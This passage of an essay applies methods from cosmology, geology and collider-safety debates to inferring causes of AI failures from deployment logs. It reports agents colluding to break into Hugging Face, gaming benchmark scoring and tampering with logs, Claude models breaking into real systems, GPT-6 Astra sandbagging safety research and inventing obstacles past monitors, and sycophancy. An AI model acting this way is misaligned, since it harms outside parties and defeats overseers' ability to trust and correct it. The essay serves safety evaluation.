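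The invented log can likewise help test explanations that make different predictions. If failures cause length, the timestamps should show failures occurring before the conversations became long. If overload causes failures, the failures should cluster late in conversations that were already long. Timestamps, if the log has them, could rule out either explanation without an experiment. But the choice of explanations to compare still matters, because a poor explanation can also be open to disproof. *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History* (Kragh, 2012) quotes the astronomer George McVittie's parody of Bondi, which says that one could invent a theory on which every planet's orbit is a circle, and it would be admirably easy to refute.

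Ellis has a worry more specific to cosmology, which is that because nobody can manipulate the conditions in which the universe began, philosophical choices partly shape cosmological theory. These choices matter more when cosmologists try to explain the universe than when they only describe it. A cruder version of the worry is that cosmologists can't do statistics at all because they have only one universe. Ćirković replies in *Laudatores Temporis Acti, or Why Cosmology is Alive and Well* that there has also been only one Earth and one history of life, and that cosmologists routinely do statistics, for instance on clusters of galaxies. This answers the cruder version but not Ellis's worry, because every galaxy astronomers observe comes from the same beginning.

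Most log analysis avoids this problem because there are many conversations to compare, but the problem does affect the study of large one-off incidents. An evaluator may have millions of ordinary conversations but only one case of hundreds of agents breaking into a company together.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters have good reason to believe in things they cannot see, such as electrons, once they can use them to produce new effects. His paper *Extragalactic Reality* (1989) argued for antirealism about astrophysics, where nobody can use the objects in this way. Its main example is the gravitational lens, a mass whose gravity bends the light of whatever lies behind it. If space were full of lenses too small to detect, astronomers could never tell how much of an object's brightness was its own, because they could not remove the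 lenses and look again, as an experimenter could in a laboratory.

According to an *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, Hacking was quite confident that certain patches of sky contain gravitational lenses. But astronomers usually explained them with several incompatible models, all literally false, so he thought no one was justified in claiming more than that the models fit the observations.

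Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, collects the replies to Hacking. Astronomers can now recognise small gravitational lenses, because the light of a lensed object brightens and fades in a way that changes in the object itself would not produce. Hacking's example of something unknowable therefore became knowable once theory and instruments improved. The argument from incompatible models would also count against most other sciences, which use models just as freely. The philosopher Dudley Shapere pointed out that astronomers use lenses to study other things, including dark matter, even though they can't move the lenses. Sandell (2010), in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, argues that astronomers do experiment. As Anderl describes the argument, astronomers use the effects of objects in the sky to produce stable results in their receivers.

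These replies seem enough to defend the reality of distant objects, but Sandell's is less help with causes. Adjusting a receiver doesn't change the star, so any confounder at the star remains. Anderl also leaves open whether experimenters have more ways than astronomers to rule out rival explanations. Experimenters have one more, because they can remove a suspected factor and see what happens.

Evaluators can intervene on an AI model, so Hacking's doubt doesn't apply to the model itself. It applies better to the motives that investigators read into the model's behaviour. Investigators can't see a motive in a log, but propose one because it would explain what an agent did, much as astronomers once proposed lenses to explain quasars. By Hacking's standard, they would have much better grounds for believing in the motive if they could change it and the behaviour then changed as they expected.

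*Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) is the best-known defence of sciences that can't experiment. While an experimenter sets up a condition and waits for the effect, a geologist starts with the effects and looks for what Cleland calls a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains better than its current rivals.

Scientists studying the extinction of the dinosaurs needed one body of evidence to establish that an asteroid had struck and another to connect the impact with the extinction. Before 1980, they had proposed disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid, among other causes. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about thirty times the usual concentration of iridium in the layer of rock from the time of the extinction, which left volcanoes and an asteroid as the plausible sources. Geologists later found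 shocked quartz in the same layer, of a kind otherwise found only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, and this convinced most of them that an asteroid had struck. Many palaeontologists still doubted that it had killed the dinosaurs until a detailed study of ammonites, which left far more fossils than dinosaurs did, indicated that the extinctions had been rapid and worldwide.

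Cleland argues that historical scientists can expect to find such traces because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many separate effects, and a few of them are enough to reveal it. If a ball breaks a window, anyone can work out what happened from a handful of the pieces. Preventing the breakage would have been easier than removing every sign of it afterwards, because each splinter would have to be dealt with separately.

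Not everyone accepts that this puts historical science on a par with experiment. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) objects that investigators can be unable to settle what happened even when an event has left more than enough traces to do so. Cleland herself allows that traces may be too small or too scattered to decode. Anderl suspects that the advantage is illusory, because a historian faces as many stories that would fit the surviving traces as an experimenter faces unknown interfering factors.

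Deployment logs are a hard case for Cleland's argument. A breaking window scatters glass even if nobody planned to record it, but a log contains only what its developer chose to store, often in one place where a single deletion can remove it. Investigators have more evidence if an incident also left traces elsewhere, such as on the servers of a company that an AI agent attacked.

### Rates without reasons

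Bondi and Thomas Gold complained in 1948 that cosmologists who relied on general relativity had so many adjustable parameters, and so few observations, that some version of their theory was sure to fit. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Observations have improved enormously since then, but Ferreira and colleagues argue that the problem now arises at a deeper level.

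Cosmologists describe dark matter, dark energy and inflation by their bulk properties, as an engineer might describe water by its density and viscosity. (Inflation is a burst of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe.) At that level, the standard model of cosmology is complete and very successful. Nobody knows the underlying physics of any of the three, and Ferreira and colleagues doubt that cosmological data will ever reveal it.

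The reason is clearest for inflation, a rapid expansion of the early universe. Physicists usually attribute it to a field whose energy follows a curve called its potential. They would like to know the curve, but they observe a slight unevenness left over from that time, which they summarise in a handful of numbers. One of these describes how the strength of the unevenness changes with scale. It would be exactly 1 if the strength didn't change, and the measured value is 0.9649 ± 0.0042. All the numbers depend on one short stretch of the curve, where the field was when it produced the unevenness astronomers can see today. Curves that agree on that stretch therefore predict nearly the same observations, even if they differ everywhere else. A 2014 catalogue of inflation models had 118 entries, and its 2024 update has 283.

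The growth of the catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects how active theorists have been, and the data have meanwhile excluded some of the simplest models. Stronger evidence is that physicists can now automatically generate large numbers of distinct models that all fit the data. The models' predictions may differ, but by too little for any foreseeable measurement to detect. Ferreira and colleagues call this permanent underdetermination, in contrast to transient underdetermination, which better data could end. They classify the question of whether dark energy changes over time as transient.

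Ferreira and colleagues compare cosmology to studying pollen grains jiggling in water. In 1905 Einstein used this motion to work out the size of water molecules, but nobody could have learned the structure of the atom from it, however carefully they measured. Physicists learned that through spectroscopy, which gave them many precise lines for each substance and let them see how electric and magnetic fields changed the lines. Ferreira and colleagues see no equivalent for inflation or dark energy, though they are more hopeful about dark matter, which laboratory detectors might pick up. They admit that such pessimism has a poor record. In the 1830s the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and within decades Gustav Kirchhoff had shown how to find out from their spectra.

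A failure rate resembles a bulk property of matter in that different underlying mechanisms can produce the same value. GPT-5.4 could fabricate facts at the same rate whether it couldn't tell that it was guessing or training had rewarded it for sounding sure. These explanations call for different remedies, but an evaluator who had only the rate would have little basis for choosing between them.

But logs contain more than rates. Some include the model's written reasoning, which can give evidence about causes, as spectra do. METR's June report found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. Unlike the spectral lines of hydrogen, however, what a model writes about its reasons is shaped by training. Developers can also change one instruction or replay a recorded conversation with a different model, so they may be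 able to test explanations that the log leaves open. Three investigations from 2026 show how much the records revealed about causes in practice.

### Three investigations from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They learned a great deal from the records about what happened. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

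The agents' motive was harder to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early account that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a benchmark. The investigators concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. This trace may help to separate the two explanations, because agents that only lacked the answers would have had little reason to continue once they had the cheat. It is close to a smoking gun in Cleland's sense, but it favours one explanation over only one rival and can't exclude a motive that nobody has proposed.

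The records also had faults. The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were incomplete, and METR received a fuller set only on 15 and 16 August, after it pointed out the gaps. Some agents had tried to tamper with logs. Those attempts left traces, as Cleland would expect, but a successful attempt might not have.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motivated the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. How the motives were produced is a question about do(X). To answer it, investigators would want to compare models that differ in their training and little else, and the transcripts of a single incident are unlikely to provide that comparison. Investigators could test the proposed motive more easily. If agents attacked to learn the scoring rules, agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation should attack less often when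 their instructions include the rules.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The explanation depends on what the models believed. They may have honestly taken the outside systems for part of the exercise, given too little weight to signs that the systems were real, or known the systems were real and gone ahead anyway. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, which counts somewhat against the last possibility. It judged that the models had discounted the evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

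That judgement is reasonable, but the line between an honest mistake and recklessness depends on how strong the signs were and how much the testers' statement contributed. The four incidents can't show how much it contributed, because the testers made it in all of them. What an evaluator would want to know is

P(break-in | do(told "simulation")) − P(break-in | do(told nothing)),

with the same signs of reality in both conditions. Records in which the statement never varies give no estimate of the second probability, unless other sessions happened to leave it out. An evaluator could estimate both in a sealed environment, though a model might notice that the environment was sealed.

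OpenAI took this further step in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. They couldn't have established the cause by comparing its success on safety work and other work, because safety tasks might be harder, which would make difficulty a confounder, as in the invented log. Counting flagged cases wouldn't have helped much either, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

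So OpenAI ran matched coding tasks and changed how it described their purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on capabilities. In Pearl's notation,

P(completed | do(safety)) − P(completed | do(capabilities)) ≈ 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06,

a drop of more than a third. If the safety versions had been harder for some unintended reason, one would expect other models to do worse on them too. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

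Cleland describes the same sequence in a chemist's laboratory. Thomas Cech was working on something else when he found products of catalysis in a solution of RNA that supposedly contained no proteins. Either proteins had contaminated the solution or RNA could act as a catalyst. Cech controlled for contamination, then removed the RNA to see whether the products still formed. His discovery that RNA can act as a catalyst won a Nobel Prize. Until he began these experiments, Cech was reasoning like a geologist or a cosmologist. Cosmologists can list possible explanations too, but they can't run experiments like his to decide between them, so they have to look for a deciding trace in the sky, which may not exist.

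OpenAI's experiment shows that the description of a task affected the model's work, but not why. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and that association is observational even though it came from an experiment. The doubts might have caused the poor work, or the same training might have produced both. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

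OpenAI still has its model, so it could narrow this down with further experiments, changing each suspected cause in turn. The chance to run more experiments may matter more than the result of any single one. In 1976 the Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for life. When they added nutrients, the soil gave off gas, as it would if it contained microbes, and heating the soil first prevented the reaction. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, which nobody had expected. The landers could not run the experiments that might have explained this, and when Cleland was writing 25 years later, two of the original investigators still maintained that they had found life.

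## Natural experiments and dangers that nobody should trigger

When investigators can't run an experiment, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, which is an event nobody arranged that changes one factor much as an experimenter would have. It can stand in for an intervention if the reason for the change had nothing to do with the outcome and nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time. The cases must also resemble the ones the investigator wants to know about, and the investigator must have been able to see the result whichever way it came out. Physicists have argued about these last two conditions for decades because they bear on whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

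Finke describes an early medical trial that shows why the reason for the change matters. In 1898 the Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger tested a diphtheria serum on 484 patients, choosing who received it by their day of admission. The logic is the same as in a natural experiment, although Fibiger arranged the assignment himself. The severity of a patient's illness doesn't determine the day they fall ill, so the treated group should have been about as sick as the other. In a deployment log, the version of a model a user got often depends on the date.

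### Two signals from one merger

Cosmologists have one almost perfect natural experiment, an event called GW170817. In August 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, from the merger of two neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) about 130 million light-years away. Gamma rays, a form of light, arrived from the same merger about two seconds later.

A journey of 130 million years lasts about 4 × 10¹⁵ seconds. If the two signals set out together, their speeds differed by about one part in 2 × 10¹⁵. Nobody knows exactly how long the merger took to produce the gamma rays, so they may have set out after the waves. But even if they left ten seconds later and made up eight of those seconds on the way, the speeds would differ by only two parts in 10¹⁵.

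Some physicists had tried to explain the accelerating expansion by changing the theory of gravity instead of adding dark energy. In many of their theories, gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds, and the merger ruled those theories out. Weinberg and White caution that a successful new theory of gravity may still turn up, since before 1915 nobody had a complete gravitational explanation for the drift of Mercury's orbit either.

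This comparison of the speeds of gravity and light is about as clean as a designed experiment could be, because both signals came from the same place and crossed the same space at the same time. Even a large error in the distance would barely affect the conclusion.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The closest precedent for bounding the risk of a catastrophe without causing it comes from particle physics. In the late 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others feared that, if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision might tip one spot into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. A third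 fear was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

Nobody could test these ideas by switching the machine on and waiting. But Hut and Rees had pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays, particles and nuclei that cross space at nearly the speed of light, collide with each other and with everything else all the time. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

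1. Cosmic rays have already produced collisions like the collider's, in far greater numbers.
2. If such collisions could cause a disaster, some of the natural ones would have done so.
3. We would be able to tell if that had happened.
4. It has not happened.
5. So the chance of a disaster at the collider is at most about the number of collisions there divided by the number in nature.

The argument works best for the vacuum. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over the machine's lifetime. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe from which a bubble of new vacuum could already have reached us. Dividing the first number by the second gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would create such a bubble. But RHIC would use gold, and nuclei that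 heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Since a collision needs two of them, the number of natural collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still extremely small.

Whether the natural collisions match the artificial ones is much less clear for strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that the Moon, which has no atmosphere and plenty of iron, has survived about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions between heavy, gold-like nuclei and iron at RHIC's energies, a million times the number planned for the collider. But two nuclei in a collider meet head-on, so the debris can end up almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and the debris keeps moving through the rock, where further collisions could tear a strangelet apart before it did any harm. If collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, the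 Moon's survival is not evidence that the collider is safe.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz accepted that worst case and looked for a better match. Two cosmic rays that collide in space can leave slow debris, and any dangerous strangelets in it would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. This bound also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, but not long enough to reach a star, would decay harmlessly in space and could still do damage at a collider. Kent (2000) examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

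Jaffe and colleagues replied that such assumptions have no physical motivation, and that finding a way around a bound doesn't make a disaster more likely. I think both points are fair, but they change what the conclusion depends on.

The case for safety then depends mainly on theory, which suggests that every step towards a dangerous strangelet is unlikely, and only secondarily on evidence from natural experiments.

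The same mismatch came up again with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. The official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008; a different Ellis from the cosmologist), relied on the survival of planets and stars hit by cosmic rays more energetic than the LHC's beams. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked whether that survival is evidence that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once, but Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that they don't. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast. The Earth or the Sun would stop it if it carried electric charge, so their survival is good evidence in that case, but a neutral one would fly straight through both.

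Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. In these scenarios, extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong below some distance. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is over about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so that errors would tend to make the danger look greater than it is.

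### We could not have seen our own destruction

The argument also requires that we could tell if a disaster had happened. We could easily tell if the Moon or a distant star had been destroyed, but we may not be able to observe our own destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They argue that our existence therefore can't rule out even the hypothesis that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years and that ours has been extraordinarily lucky.

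For most disasters they have a simple answer, which is to look at other objects. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay is harder, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and nobody can see it coming. For this case they use the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose decay strikes at random, with an average waiting time τ. A region then survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ), and the formation dates that observers find for their planets should follow

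f*(t) ∝ f(t) e^(−t/τ),

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang. If τ were a billion years, a planet formed three billion years later than another would count for only e⁻³, or a twentieth, as much. Nearly all observers would live on old planets. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, from which Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. They took the risk from nature as at most one in a billion per year and the risk from colliders as at least a thousand times smaller, which gives 10⁻¹² per year.

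Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* calls this a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date gives no information about that rate. The factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if a catastrophe before the planet's birth would have prevented it from forming. Vacuum decay could do that, but an asteroid strike could not, so the reasoning may still hold for vacuum decay, the one case where Tegmark and Bostrom really needed it. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues' evidence implies that the collider risk is only ten times smaller than the natural one, not a thousand times, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being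 true was small compared with 10⁻¹².

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that might kill everyone but don't always, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argue that the historical record makes such events look rarer than they are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains an earlier version of the idea, that we may well face a huge catastrophe tomorrow even though we can't find traces of a past one that would have prevented us from existing.

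In their main example, a supervolcano erupts with probability 0.5 in each period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption in a given period and 50 have one that humanity survives. The 550 planets where humanity survives therefore show 50 eruptions, a rate of one in 11, which understates the true rate of one in two by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known danger and works out what survivors would see, whereas we have the record and want to infer the danger. Suppose 11 periods have passed with one eruption. That record is about 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption per period is 1/11 as it is if the chance is 1/2, just as with one head in 11 coin tosses. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't change this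 ratio, because the chance of surviving the one eruption is 0.1 on either hypothesis.

The evidence has two parts. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Given survival, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the effect described in the shadow argument. Together they favour the lower rate by 280 divided by 4, roughly the same 72 as before. On Thomas's reading, Ćirković and colleagues had in effect left out the factor of 280 from survival.

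Thomas also imagines a Martian, in no danger from volcanoes on Earth, who reads the same geological record. The Martian would take the record at face value, and we have essentially the same evidence. By contrast, surveying centenarians gives poor evidence about whether their diet prevents fatal heart attacks, because the researcher picked them for having survived. Following people on that diet from youth and finding that they all reach 100 would be good evidence for it.

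Part of this argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which Thomas admits is controversial. Still, the argument seems right to me, and it largely restores Hut and Rees's case.

The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the naive estimate is probably fine, although its author acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

Evaluators who read deployment logs are mostly in the Martian's position, since few AI failures would stop them from reading about the failure afterwards. The centenarians are a more realistic warning, because an evaluator who studied only companies still in business after adopting AI agents would learn little about how often agents ruin companies.

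### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

By this point several experts had found faults in one another's reasoning about a risk that all of them considered tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that matters. A calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability we want is

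P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. At that level, practically all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

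One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were also experts with strong reasons to be careful, but their model left out the lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the explosion's energy.

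The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean that the bridge will fall. Ord and colleagues concede the difficulty, but they calculate how low this probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims so low a figure should justify it.

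Several independent arguments for safety are better than one, because they would all have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing several. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge, so the Earth or the Sun would stop them. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, we would see the effects in dense stars. The first two arguments both draw on quantum theory, so they may share a flaw. The evidence from dense stars depends on different facts, so it adds more than another argument about evaporation would.

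### Before and after a release

AI developers regularly create natural experiments by releasing a model, rolling one back or changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The system changes quickly while most of its users stay the same, so analysts can compare logs from before and after the change without provoking failures.

The obvious comparison is between the average failure rates on each side, but it goes wrong if the rate was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series allows for the trend by fitting

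rate(t) = a + bt + cD + d(t − t₀)D,

where t₀ is the time of the change and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The old trend is a + bt, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure rate climbs from 30 to 37 per 100,000 turns over eight weeks, by one each week. The developer then changes the system prompt, and the next week's rate is 24. The old trend would have given 38, so the estimated effect is a drop of 14. Comparing 24 with the earlier average of 33.5 would have given a drop of only 9.5.

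If the analyst checks a million turns a week, chance would move a rate of 38 up or down by about 2. Real differences between weeks would add to that, but a drop of 14 would probably still stand out. The method is much weaker for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million turns, halving its rate changes the expected weekly count from 1 to 0.5, which no analyst could detect within a few weeks.

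An interrupted time series also can't separate the new prompt from anything else that happened that week. Difference-in-differences handles some of these coincidences by adding a group that the change didn't reach:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the other group).

Suppose the new prompt goes to users of a chat app but not to business customers, and exams begin in the same week. The failure rate rises from 40 to 52 per 100,000 in the app and from 20 to 26 among the businesses. If both rates would have risen by the same amount without the new prompt, its estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 failures per 100,000. But both rates rose by 30%, so if the week's other changes multiplied them by the same factor instead of adding the same amount, the prompt had no effect. Analysts can check earlier weeks to see whether the two groups usually move by similar amounts or similar percentages,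 although that pattern may not have continued.

Neither method can separate the effects of changes that reach the same users at the same time. For example, OpenAI reported that its sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new way of using feedback from users, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy and began the rollback about a day later. Logs from that week could show that the model became more sycophantic and then less so, but they would be poor evidence about which of the update's changes was responsible.

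Another problem with rollbacks is that developers order them because something has gone wrong. If a developer reacts to an unusually bad week, the next week will probably be better whether or not the rollback helped. Publicity can instead increase failures, since users who have read about one may try to reproduce it. New models also attract people with harder tasks, and a developer may replace the program that counts failures in the same month as the model.

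The approach behind the reanalysis of statins and cancer, which Finke calls target trial emulation, is useful here too. Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst writes down the experiment that would have answered the question, then checks how the records differ from it. Researchers compared two Covid vaccines this way, using health records for 902,235 people in each group. For a model release, the imagined experiment would assign users to the old or new model at random. An analyst who writes that down will soon notice if the real users chose which model to use. A developer can often do better by actually assigning users at random during a gradual release, at least when the failure is mild enough to risk.

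### A clean record and a more capable model

Suppose a model has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe. If Thomas is right, we need not discount that record merely because the people reading it survived. It is good evidence that this model rarely causes catastrophes in the conditions in which people have used it. But developers and regulators usually want to know about the next model, and the comparison with colliders does not extend to that question.

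Physicists could cite cosmic rays as evidence that the LHC was safe because the most energetic ones produce collisions above 100 TeV, compared with 14 TeV at the LHC. A developer releasing a more capable model has only the records of less capable ones. Using those records to argue that the new model is safe is like arguing that the LHC must be safe because smaller colliders haven't destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude dangers that become possible only after people develop new technology, and a new model's abilities may well create such dangers.

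Even physicists can't reuse the old argument for a new collider without new calculations. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes the proposed machine might make and how many the Earth would trap. They also included several astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had considered before. They could use a well-tested theory to work out which features of the new machine mattered, but evaluators have no comparable theory for working out which of a new model's abilities matter.

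GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research is a mild example. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost none, so even a perfect record of the older model's behaviour would have given no warning.

The formula from Ord and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a developer calculates from past logs that the next model has one chance in 10 million of causing a catastrophe in its first year if it behaves like the last one. If there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the calculated risk. These inputs are invented, but collecting another billion conversations with the old model would hardly change the total, while evidence about the new model would.

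Ord and colleagues suggest one check that past records allow. A method that estimates the risk of a catastrophe may also predict how often smaller accidents of the same kind should happen, and investigators can compare those predictions with the record. A developer could use one model's logs to predict the next model's minor failures, and repeat this for each release. If the predictions were often wrong, the developer would have little reason to trust the same method on catastrophes. Usually accurate predictions would be some evidence for the method, though a new ability could still produce a failure with no smaller version in the logs.

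## Missed failures and false alarms in the data

To compare logs from before and after a release, or to check a forecast against them, evaluators need to count the failures in the logs. The count will be partly wrong, because any search will miss some failures and flag some harmless turns. Astronomers have both problems when they count stars or galaxies, and they have developed ways to measure the errors.

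### Why catalogues favour luminous objects

A telescope detects an object only if enough of its light arrives, so a survey finds luminous objects at greater distances than dim ones. Suppose two kinds of stars are spread evenly through space, and one kind is 100 times as luminous as the other. If a survey can detect the dim stars out to 100 light-years, it can detect the luminous ones out to 1,000 light-years, because light weakens with the square of distance. The survey therefore covers 1,000 times as much volume for luminous stars. If its catalogue lists 50 stars of each kind, the dim ones are actually 1,000 times as common, because the survey found them in a thousandth of the volume.

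Astronomers call this Malmquist bias, after Gunnar Malmquist, who described it in 1922. It also makes stars seem to become more luminous with distance, because the catalogue contains only luminous stars beyond 100 light-years. In supernova surveys the effect is only hundredths of a magnitude, but that is enough to matter in the dispute over whether dark energy changes over time.

To correct for the bias, astronomers use a selection function, the probability S(q) that an object with properties q enters the catalogue at all. Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling*, describe it as the link between what a model predicts and what a catalogue should contain:

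expected number in the catalogue = (number that exist) × S(q).

Dividing the catalogued number by S(q) therefore gives an estimate of how many exist. Within 1,000 light-years, S is 1 for the luminous stars and 1/1,000 for the dim ones, so a catalogue with 50 of each gives estimates of 50 luminous stars and 50,000 dim ones. If a search has several stages, their probabilities multiply. Three stages that each keep 80% of the real objects reaching them keep 51% overall.

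When Rix and colleagues applied the correction to about 100,000 white dwarfs catalogued by the Gaia satellite, the most common brightness moved by four magnitudes, a factor of 40 in luminosity. They also stress that a selection function has to cover objects the catalogue doesn't contain. For objects fainter than the survey's limit, the number of detections and S are both zero, so dividing one by the other can't show how many such objects exist.

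### Adding artificial signals to real data

Astronomers can measure S by checking a catalogue against a more complete list of the same objects, but often no such list exists. They can also add artificial signals to real data and count how many the search recovers.

NASA's Kepler telescope looked for planets by the slight dimming they cause when they cross in front of their stars. Astronomers added artificial dimmings to the recorded brightness of real stars on a large scale, then ran the usual software on the result. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019), they measured separately how many of these dimmings the software detected and how many of those a second program accepted as planets. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that the results varied significantly between versions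 of the software, so each version needs its own test. A log search would also need a new test if the developer replaced the model that does the flagging.

False alarms were harder to measure, because the astronomers needed data that contained the telescope's quirks but no planets. They inverted the brightness records, so that a planet's dimming became a brightening, which the software ignored. They also shuffled the order of the observing seasons, so that the dimmings from real planets no longer repeated regularly. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025) explains that anything the software still detected had to be a false alarm. Nobody has an equally simple way to remove real failures from conversation logs while keeping what causes false alarms, so log analysts need people to establish which turns are harmless.

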